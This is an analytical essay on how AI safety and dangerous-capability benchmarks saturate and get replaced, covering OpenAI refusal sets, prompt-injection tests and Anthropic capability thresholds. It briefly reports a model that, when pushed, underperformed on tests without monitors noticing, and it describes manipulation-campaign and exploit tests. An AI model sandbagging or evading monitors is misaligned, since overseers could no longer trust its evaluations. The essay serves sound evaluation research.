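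The 60 benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. Among the safety benchmarks in Stanford's data, most models pass nearly all of Anthropic Red Team, so it may well be saturated. HarmBench has a much lower average pass rate, but an average over dozens of models doesn't show whether the best five have similar scores.

### Looking at how models pass

Models with identical scores may still have solved the items in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether those differences can predict how the models would do on harder items. The experiment recreates saturation in past data:

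1. Take seven or eight models from one half-year as references, and eight models from the next half-year as targets.
2. Call an item saturated if the three best reference models all get it right.
3. Collect the transcripts of saturated items that each target model solved correctly. Since every answer is right, the scores contain no information about which model is better.
4. Predict each target's ability on the remaining, harder items from these transcripts and the references' results. Compare the prediction with the ability that IRT gives when the model actually takes the harder items.

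The researchers tried several ways of making the prediction for 16 target models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

| Basis of the prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The average ability of the reference models | about 1.4 |
| A language model scores each transcript by itself | 1.01 |
| An embedding of the transcript | 1.01 |
| Simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| A language model compares two transcripts at a time | 0.26 |

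Comparing pairs of transcripts reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.27, and the typical error in ability fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. None of the other methods was significantly better than using the references' average. However, that baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than those of the previous half-year.

Hiding the models' reasoning made the error in the comparisons three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models often don't release the full reasoning, so outside testers may be unable to use the method where it would be most valuable, and the main experiments relied mostly on open-weight models once reasoning models had appeared.

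The method also failed when a new type of model arrived, as comparisons based on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. A tester who used it to decide whether a new model needed stronger safeguards could miss the sort of jump in capability the test was meant to detect.

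All these benchmarks measure capabilities. Refusals probably give a judge less to compare, because short refusals look much alike. A model's reasoning might still show how close it came to complying.

### OpenAI's Standard and Challenging sets

Developers generally deal with saturation by writing a harder test, and OpenAI has published enough results to follow what happens next. The results appear in system cards, which are the safety reports that accompany its new models. In December 2024, in the card for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) reported scores on a Standard set of harmful requests and on a Challenging set, which it had created because its models were close to perfect on the first. A language model graded whether each response broke OpenAI's rules. Both this card and the Standard set also covered over-refusal:

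| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: safe responses to harmful requests | 99% | 99.5% | 99% | 100% |
| Challenging: safe responses to harmful requests | 71.3% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 92% |
| Standard: harmless requests answered | 91% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 94% |

On the Standard set, o1 is one percentage point better than GPT-4o. On the Challenging set, the share of unsafe responses falls from 28.7% for GPT-4o to 8% for o1, a large improvement that the Standard set could not have shown. The Challenging set separated these two generations of models, as OpenAI wanted, but it did little to separate the models that came after GPT-4o. The three o1 models are within 1.4 points of one another on it, and OpenAI later described o3 and o4-mini as roughly on par with o1 on these tests.

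XSTest is a public collection of harmless requests that look harmful, which OpenAI describes as edge cases. Yet all four models answered more of them than of the harmless requests in the Standard set. Developers may have learned to handle the kind of wording XSTest uses, or the Standard set may have contained some requests whose harmlessness is debatable. Either way, a designer who calls a set difficult is only predicting how models will do. If a model scores higher on the supposedly harder set, that set isn't harder for that model, and the high score is no evidence that the model can handle anything more difficult than the ordinary items.

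### The Production Benchmarks

By August 2025, OpenAI had a third set, the Production Benchmarks, made up of conversations, mostly multi-turn, that resemble difficult examples from real use. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, gives results on both this set and the Standard one. OpenAI wrote that its recent models had saturated the Standard set and that it would soon stop publishing it.

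Averaging the categories in each set with equal weight gives these scores:

| Model | Standard set | Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 84.8% |

Scores on the Production Benchmarks are much lower and further apart than on the Standard set. The models also rank differently, with GPT-4o falling from second to last and gpt-oss-20b rising from last to second. Differences of a point on the Standard set may be noise, so the new order is probably the better guide to how these models handle difficult conversations.

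The Production Benchmarks may still be unfair to the older models. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, which is a loose form of adversarial filtering. It does not list those models, but GPT-4o and o4-mini were both available at the time. gpt-oss-120b leads o4-mini by 0.7 points on the Standard set and by 5.6 on the Production Benchmarks. Some of the larger lead could be because o4-mini's failures helped shape the test.

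The same document gives some idea of what makes the new items hard. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests of the Standard kind, gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 97.9% of those about non-violent crime. Its rate was only 69.2% in the Production Benchmarks' category for non-violent wrongdoing, which by design contains no such jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company's offline tests are typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns already contain bad responses from past models. A model has to depart from what seems to be its own previous behaviour, which is a different problem from recognising a jailbreak.

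### One model, three sets of scores

OpenAI has kept the name "Production Benchmarks" ever since, so the scores look like a continuous series. They aren't one. The addendum of November 2025 gave scores for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and OpenAI published new scores for the same model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) in March and again in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July:

| Category | November 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
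|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 86.0% | 83.7% | 99.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 93.4% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Violence (later renamed "gore") | 93.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| Sexual content | 89.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.1% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between March and July, GPT-5.1 Thinking's rate of unsafe responses about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 16.3% to 1.0%. Its rate for violence rose from 7% to 20% between November and July. OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model for these comparisons, so the model may have changed a little. The larger shifts more likely come from changes to the conversations, the grader or the grader's rules.

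GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 86.0% on non-violent wrongdoing in November but 99.0% in the July table, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7%. Comparing GPT-5.1 Thinking's November score with Sol's July score would suggest that OpenAI had eliminated nine-tenths of the unsafe responses in eight months, but all of that apparent progress comes from the change in measurement.

Even a comparison within one card can look different later. In March, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement in this category, from 92.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 100% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In July, the score for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 99.3%, which reduces the gain from 7.7 points to 0.7.

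All eight of GPT-5.4 Thinking's scores in the July table are identical to those from March, while seven of the eight for GPT-5.1 Thinking changed. GPT-5.4 Thinking's hate score stayed at 94.3% even though OpenAI had since merged that category with harassment, where the model had scored only 79.0%. OpenAI may have copied the old results for this model instead of running it again. If so, comparisons between GPT-5.4 and the other models in the July table have the same problem as comparisons between cards.

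In the March card, OpenAI cautioned only that values for older models might vary slightly from those published at launch. By July, it was giving a much stronger warning that readers should generally not compare scores in the table directly with scores from elsewhere, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The changes in GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores justify this warning and show that readers needed it sooner.

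### What a single table can show

Within the July table, the picture is fairly flat. These are averages of the eight categories:

| Model | Average | Average without gore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 91.6% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 96.2% |

Scores rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and have not clearly risen since. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore, where Sol scored 70.8% and the two smaller versions about 60%.

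Some categories in the Production Benchmarks have also become saturated. All seven models in the table scored at least 98.7% on non-violent wrongdoing, about a year after the benchmarks first appeared. Other categories are too small to show modest differences between models. If each conversation counts once, as a pass or a failure, all the published scores could come from as few as 53 conversations on extremism and 65 on gore. With 53 conversations on extremism, the difference between GPT-5.4 Thinking's 100% and GPT-5.5 Thinking's 92.5% would be four failures.

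When two models are tested on the same conversations, a tester can use a paired test, which counts only the conversations that one model passes and the other fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses one. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% on hate, 7.7 points below GPT-5.3 Instant, but the difference was not statistically significant. On sexual content, a smaller drop of 5.1 points was significant, probably because that category has more conversations. A paired test can't compare an old result on one set with a new result on another, so replacing a set also makes it harder to tell a real change from noise.

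For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI changed the metric to a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its written responses. It reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all of its safety evaluations. Because OpenAI presents both models' results together, they are a sounder basis for claiming progress than any comparison with the July figures. OpenAI also repeats its warning about earlier cards and adds changes in the evaluations to the reasons.

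### Replacements that fill up in their turn

OpenAI has replaced its other safety tests in the same way. Before the GPT-5.4 launch, it swapped a jailbreak test based on the academic benchmark StrongReject for one in which attackers adapt over several turns. GPT-5.1 Thinking had resisted 96.7% of the StrongReject attacks, but it did clearly worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking on the new test. The old test had therefore missed a weakness, which OpenAI could see only because it ran the older model on the new test.

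Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, saturated for a less encouraging reason. The models had learned the collection of attacks used in the tests. On attacks hidden in connected services such as email, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 78.1% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 99.8%. OpenAI notes that these attacks came from the same data it had used for training, so the scores don't show how well a model would resist new attacks.

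With GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI introduced new tests that use GPT-Red, its automated attacker. By September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had raised the rate of resisting hidden instructions from 96.23% to 99.79%. Successful attacks on this one test therefore fell from about 38 in 1,000 to 2, which is good evidence of improvement against this attacker. On the companion test, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions directly, Astra reached 99.99%, and OpenAI called that test saturated about two months after introducing it.

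A replacement test can also count failures differently. OpenAI's older mental-health tests graded only the last response in a fixed conversation. The newer ones use a simulated user who responds to what the model says, and they report the percentage of all the model's messages that comply with the rules. A model that sent 20 messages in each conversation, one of them unsafe, would score 95%. The new conversations may be harder, but the scoring is more forgiving. OpenAI introduced the newer tests partly because older ones had saturated, but the last three Instant models in the May 2026 card scored 100%, 100% and 99.9% on mental health, so this test no longer separates them either.

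### What connects an old test to a new one

As with the two versions of METR's time horizon, only models that took both a retired test and its replacement can link the two sets of scores. GPT-4o and o4-mini took all three of OpenAI's refusal sets. The table uses the category averages from the gpt-oss card for the Standard set and the Production Benchmarks. For o4-mini's score on the Challenging set, it uses o1's, since OpenAI described them as about equal:

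| Model | Standard | Challenging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 71% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 99% | about 92% | 83% |

The Production Benchmarks are ten points easier than the Challenging set for GPT-4o but about nine points harder for o4-mini. The two models are 21 points apart on one set and less than 2 apart on the other. No single conversion between the sets could be right for both models.

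Some of the disagreement may come from updates to GPT-4o between the two cards, changes to the grader, or the categories' different weights. But the two sets probably also test different things. Models such as o1 and o4-mini reason about OpenAI's rules before they answer, which may help much more with a single tricky request than with a long conversation that has already gone wrong. If so, the Production Benchmarks are not simply a harder version of the Challenging set, and progress on one would not carry over to the other.

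Saturation further weakens the link between old and new scores. On requests about violent wrongdoing, all four models in the gpt-oss card scored 100% on the Standard set, yet their scores on the Production Benchmarks ranged from 63.3% to 84.5%. An old score of 100% could therefore correspond to any value in that range or outside it. A developer who introduces a new test only after the old one is saturated will have plenty of models that took both, but their old scores will be too similar to help link the two.

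While the old test can still separate models, the developer needs to run both tests on several models of different quality, with the same model versions and grader. It would also help to write some of the new items without looking at any model's failures, as Lin and colleagues did for TruthfulQA, so that existing models don't start at a disadvantage.

OpenAI came close to this when it changed the scoring of HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions. The old scores tended to reward long answers. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI introduced an adjustment for length, rescored three earlier models, and printed the adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side. On the version for clinicians, GPT-5.5 Instant leads GPT-5.3 Instant by 6.9 points before the adjustment and 5.5 after it, so longer answers explain about a fifth of the lead.

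Old sets are also worth running after they saturate. A new model that dropped from 99% to 95% on the Standard set would be complying with plain requests that its predecessors refused, and a harder test might not reveal this. Running the old set takes few resources, and continuing to publish the results would let people outside the company notice the drop.

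## Using hard tasks to rule a dangerous capability in or out

Developers also retire and replace dangerous-capability tests. The results of these tests matter more because developers' own rules base a model's safeguards on its capabilities. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes stricter protections against misuse and theft for Opus 4, the more capable model. A developer may treat failure on a hard tier as ruling a capability out and success as ruling it in, but both inferences require assumptions that the score doesn't establish.

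### The ruling-out argument

The argument from failure runs as follows:

1. Any model able to cause the harm would pass these tasks.
2. The testers brought out the model's full ability.
3. The model failed.
4. So the model can't cause the harm.

The logic is valid, but the first two premises are rarely certain, so a failure only lowers the probability that the model is dangerous. How much it lowers it depends on the difficulty of the test. Suppose that experts put the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 30% before testing it. Bayes' rule gives these chances after three invented tests:

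| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance after a failure | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 80% | 2% | 35% |
| Well matched | 90% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| Very hard | 10% | 1% | 28% | 81% |

Failing the very hard test hardly changes the experts' estimate, because most capable models fail it too, but failing the easy test almost rules the capability out. The best tasks for ruling out a capability are therefore easier than causing the harm, but anyone causing the harm would have to be able to do them.

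Anthropic designed one of its sets of AI research tasks to help rule out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. The tasks are small versions of projects that its researchers have worked on, and a model that can't do most of them could not do that job. A score below 0.6 therefore counts as strong evidence that the model can't automate the job.

### Whether the testers got the model's best work

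A model can score poorly because the test setup is weak. On those research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that the newer model scored lower partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older one. Both scores were far enough below 0.6 that the conclusion probably didn't depend on the prompts.

Sometimes the setup determines whether a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of making low-level code run faster. The threshold is a 300-fold speedup, which represents 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). This was more than twice its result with the standard setup, so a tester who had used only that setup would have measured a speedup below 214-fold and put the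 model under the threshold.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when only the best of its 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answers were right. That reasoning doesn't apply to hacking, where an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works.

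Refusals can also look like inability. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in creating biological threats, with a threshold of 80%. The model scored 63.33%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The two scores imply that the model refused about 16 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right. If it had answered the refused questions equally well, it would have scored 86%, which is above the threshold. Testers can avoid this guesswork by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had little or no training to refuse.

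A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. Because the model was instructed to do this, the result doesn't show that it would underperform unprompted, but it does make a clean monitoring record less reassuring. Person-fit statistics can detect a model that fails only selected items, but they are much worse at detecting one that underperforms evenly across items.

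### A bar higher than the harm requires

The first premise is false when a test requires more than an attacker needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met the test's five criteria for one of the ten pathogens, but even the lower of the two levels of concern requires a model to meet them for all ten.

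The threshold requires a model to succeed on all ten pathogens, though an attacker would need only one. A model with an independent 80% chance of success on each would meet it only 11% of the time, so falling short is little evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. Anthropic does not rely on the result. It doubts that the automatic grading reflects whether a design would work, plans to drop the test, and already applies the safeguards meant for models that could help people make known biological weapons.

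Developers can also make the threshold for concern harder to reach from one model to the next. In one trial, Anthropic had PhD-level participants write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus with a model's help, and counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as the sign of an important increase in capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model would not have raised concern under either threshold. However, a later model whose users averaged 3 would have raised concern under the old threshold but not under the new one.

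### Tests made from models' failures

Ruling out a dangerous capability is especially risky when the test was built from models' own mistakes. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) warned researchers against understating what language models can do. Many of the failures that researchers cited to counter hype came from outdated models or from tests containing only items that a particular model had failed, so they don't show what current models can do in general. Bowman argued that underclaiming leaves society less prepared for the harm that capable systems might cause.

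A model that solves 900 of 1,000 hacking tasks would score 0% on a test made of the other 100, and a reader who saw only that score might think the model can't hack at all.

There are good reasons to publish such tests, but they don't justify using one to rule out a dangerous capability. The failures are real, and anyone thinking of relying on the model needs to know about them. Exaggerating what models can do is also harmful, as Bowman accepts. On a behaviour test, keeping the failures makes a model look more dangerous, so the error is at least on the cautious side. A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should report the score on the original 1,000 tasks.

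### The hard subset of SWE-bench Verified

One of Anthropic's tests for ruling out a dangerous capability used problems chosen by how long they would take a person to solve. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI released after professional developers had checked them. The developers also estimated how long each problem would take to fix, and put 196 of them at less than 15 minutes. In May 2025, Anthropic selected the 42 valid problems with estimates of more than an hour.

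These problems served as a checkpoint on the way to automated AI research. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, and a model would reach the threshold by passing more than 50% of the problems, averaged over ten runs. Later tests used 45 problems. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method:

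| Model | Average solved | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 37% | 24% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 47% | 33% to 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47% | 33% to 61% |

All four models scored below the threshold, and all four intervals contain it. The intervals treat the problems as a sample of the work the checkpoint is about, and 42 or 45 is a small sample. Running each problem ten times reduces random variation in the results but adds no new problems. Even if the 450 attempts by Opus 4.5 counted as 450 separate problems, the interval would run from 42% to 51%. Distinguishing a pass rate of 47% from one of 50% would take about 860 problems, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 in total.

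Anthropic described Opus 4.5 as just below the threshold, which is accurate for these 45 problems. But the result is nearly as compatible with the model being above the threshold on two-to-eight-hour tasks in general. The tier is also somewhat easier than the checkpoint, since it can include problems that take 70 minutes, which makes a failure more informative and a pass less informative.

Faulty problems could also have kept scores below 50%. OpenAI later audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. If faults had made four of Anthropic's 45 problems impossible to pass, Opus 4.5 would have solved 21 of the remaining 41, or 51%, and crossed the threshold.

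By February 2026, Anthropic had already met the security standard that the checkpoint called for, so the exact score mattered less. By September it had stopped running this whole group of automated tests, explaining that recent models had beaten the highest human results on many of them. OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified and encouraged others to switch to the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models are quickly nearing the maximum score on that test too. OpenAI reports that their pass rates on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

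### The ruling-in argument

The argument from success has its own premises:

1. Only a model with the dangerous ability could pass these tasks.
2. A model that passes them would also succeed in the world.
3. The model passed.
4. So the model can cause the harm.

Crossing a ruling-out threshold doesn't show that a model has the dangerous capability. In one checkpoint test, which involved removing near-duplicate lines from a file, Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or 33%, above the threshold of 20%. Anthropic concluded only that the test could no longer rule the capability out, not that the model had reached the checkpoint.

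Shortcuts undermine the first premise. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing dangerous biology from a model's training data would keep the model from learning it. They found that WMDP, the multiple-choice test of biology related to bioweapons, includes easy questions that models can answer without dangerous knowledge, through shortcuts such as clues in the answer options. They therefore also used a stricter subset that leaves those questions out.

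Suppose that each question has four options and that 30% of the questions can be answered using shortcuts. A model with no knowledge of the subject would get all of those right and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of 47.5%. On the stricter subset, it would score 25%. The full test would make the model look fairly knowledgeable and hide that removing the data had worked. Filtering serves the same purpose here as in AFLite.

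A model can also pass a hard task by relying on memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI thinks that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score, so it built another version from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version.

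A model that passes a hard test may still be unable to cause serious harm, because test tasks tend to be short and clearly specified, while causing serious harm usually takes many steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

Opus 4.5 crossed most of the thresholds on Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. On the research tasks, for example, it scored 0.604 against a limit of 0.6. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't do an entry-level researcher's whole job, because the tests cover only short pieces of that job. None of the 18 staff members surveyed thought it could.

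The survey for Opus 4.6 was less clear than its summary suggests. Anthropic asked sixteen staff members whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave positive answers and found that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16. Following up was reasonable because some of their answers had been inconsistent, but doing so only for positive answers meant the count could only fall.

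### A manipulation test near its ceiling

In September 2026, a model's score on a test of political influence campaigns reached the range of a danger threshold, but Anthropic still did not rule the capability in. The test measures whether a model can run such a campaign on simulated social media. In one scenario, the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, it tries to inflame social divisions. The simulation bans accounts and limits how often they can post, which tests whether the model adapts. The test's three difficulty levels differ in the number of false personas, the platforms used and the length of the campaign.

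Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level, using helpful-only versions of its models. These are the median scores at the hardest level, out of 32:

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two levels for manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships with people, exploit their trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used targets simulated by Claude instead of real people.

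The first reason, saturation, is weak by itself. A score near the ceiling may understate what a model can do, and the test still separated Mythos 5.1 from the other three models. Saturation would be a good reason for doubt if models just below Tier 2 also scored around 29. Anthropic does say the test no longer clearly distinguishes capability levels near the threshold.

The second reason is stronger, because nobody knows whether a campaign that persuades simulated users would persuade people. Yet the same objection applied when the scores were reassuring. In its report on Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". In the September figures, Opus 5 scored only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.1 in one scenario.

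Anthropic's two conclusions would be consistent if simulated users are easier to manipulate than people. A model's failure to manipulate them would then be good evidence that it lacks the capability, while success would be only weak evidence that it could manipulate people. A trial with human volunteers could check whether simulated users are in fact easier to manipulate. Anthropic is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test. The fully trained versions of the models refused to run the campaigns.

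### OpenAI's Critical finding

OpenAI ruled a capability in when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. According to OpenAI, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

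Part of the evidence came from benchmarks on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Exploiting software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

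The best evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, along with standard research tools, and told it to break into both. Human experts supervised the tests for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

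Irregular's FrontierCyber results were less alarming. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets or solve any of the seven challenges in the Elite tier. Someone who relied on that tier would have ruled out a dangerous capability in a model that had broken into a browser and an operating system elsewhere. Seven challenges are also very few, since a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

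Tool access may explain some of the difference. OpenAI ran Astra at a very high reasoning setting with web access and up to 64 additional agents, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. The targets also differed, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

Because OpenAI used real software, its test was closer to real-world conditions. It still differed from a real attack, as no defenders were trying to stop Astra and Astra had the source code. Two products are also not "many" critical systems, even with Irregular's other successes added. OpenAI's finding therefore goes a little beyond its evidence, but in the cautious direction. If it was wrong, some legitimate users face unnecessary restrictions, whereas wrongly ruling the capability out could have given attackers a very powerful tool.

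### What developers do when the tests run out

Both companies have exhausted many of their tests, and they have responded differently from one area to another:

| Area | State of the tests | Response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research (Anthropic) | Models passed most thresholds | Rely on staff experience and measures of research speed | Threshold not crossed |
| Manipulation (Anthropic) | Near the ceiling | Develop a more realistic test | Inconclusive |
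| Cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Two older tests saturated | Use harder benchmarks and real targets | Critical |
| Biology, help for novices (OpenAI) | Two of four tests possibly saturated | Assume that the model has the capability | High |

Staff experience can cover long projects that no benchmark includes, but outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic bases its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 partly on daily use of the model and partly on internal measures, many of them secret, of whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. It also places the model on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic acknowledges that it has become less confident in its assessment of this risk, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated.

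A developer can make a doubtful conclusion matter less by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this for biology by applying its High safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic similarly published the kind of sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 that its rules require for models that cross the research threshold.

Harder tests bring back the problem of deciding what score would signal danger. OpenAI introduced three new tests for its Critical level in biology. In one, a model must predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, but it says choosing a threshold for this task is difficult. Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30. The test shows some improvement between the models, but it is much weaker evidence of how far Astra is from being able to help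 an expert design a new biological weapon.

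## Estimating harm in use from a deliberately hard test

A behaviour test made of hard items is good at finding failures, but its score doesn't show how often a model will fail in use. A model that fails 20% of a hard tier might give one bad answer in 5,000 requests from ordinary users, or one in five to somebody who sends only hard requests. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent average traffic. It gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18.

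### Traffic, failure rate and severity

To estimate harm in use, a developer needs to know how often people send each kind of request and how much damage a failure does. If $q_t$ is the share of real requests that belong to tier $t$, $f_t$ is the model's failure rate on that tier and $s_t$ is the average harm from one failure, the expected harm per request is

$$H = \sum_t q_t \, f_t \, s_t$$

This resembles the formula for a benchmark's headline score, except that the weights depend on what users ask and the consequences of the model's errors, rather than on which items the designer chose.

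Suppose that a model fails 20% of hard requests, which make up 0.1% of traffic, and 0.1% of the rest:

| Tier | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
| All requests | 100% | 0.12% | 1,199 |

Only about a sixth of the failures come from the hard tier. Halving its failure rate would prevent 100 failures per million requests, while halving the easy tier's rate would prevent about 500. A developer whose only goal is fewer failures would gain more from working on the easy requests, even though a 99.9% pass rate makes that tier seem to need no more work.

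Severity can reverse this. If a failure on a hard request does 20 times as much harm as one on an easy request, the hard tier accounts for 80% of the harm. The two tiers are equal when hard failures are about five times as bad. Failures on disguised requests for weapons may well be that much worse, but some requests are hard only because they are ambiguous, and failing those may do little harm. A higher failure rate can also come with low severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on one category of sexual content, but that researchers who read its answers judged the violations to be of low severity.

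The result is just as sensitive to the traffic shares. If hard requests made up 1% of traffic instead of 0.1%, they would cause two-thirds of the failures. Small shares are also hard to measure. If the true share of hard conversations were 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, but a count of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

### How benchmarks treat likelihood and severity

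Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, propose a simpler version of this calculation. They multiply the share of a category's benchmark prompts that a model doesn't refuse by the share of real queries in that category. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

| Category | Prompts refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused queries per million |
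|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last column follows the paper's formula. The paper prints values equal to about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't follow from the other columns and put the two categories in the wrong order. The paper's main point still holds with the corrected values. The refusal rates are all within 17 percentage points of one another, but the estimated number of unrefused queries varies by a factor of about 800.

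These are still not estimates of harm. The benchmark prompts may be harder than the average real query in the same category, and if so, the model would refuse a larger share of the real queries it should refuse. Many people who ask for sexual content want legal fiction, so an answer may harm nobody. The formula also leaves out severity. Violence would rank above sexual content if the average unrefused query about violence did more than about six times as much harm as the average unrefused query about sexual content.

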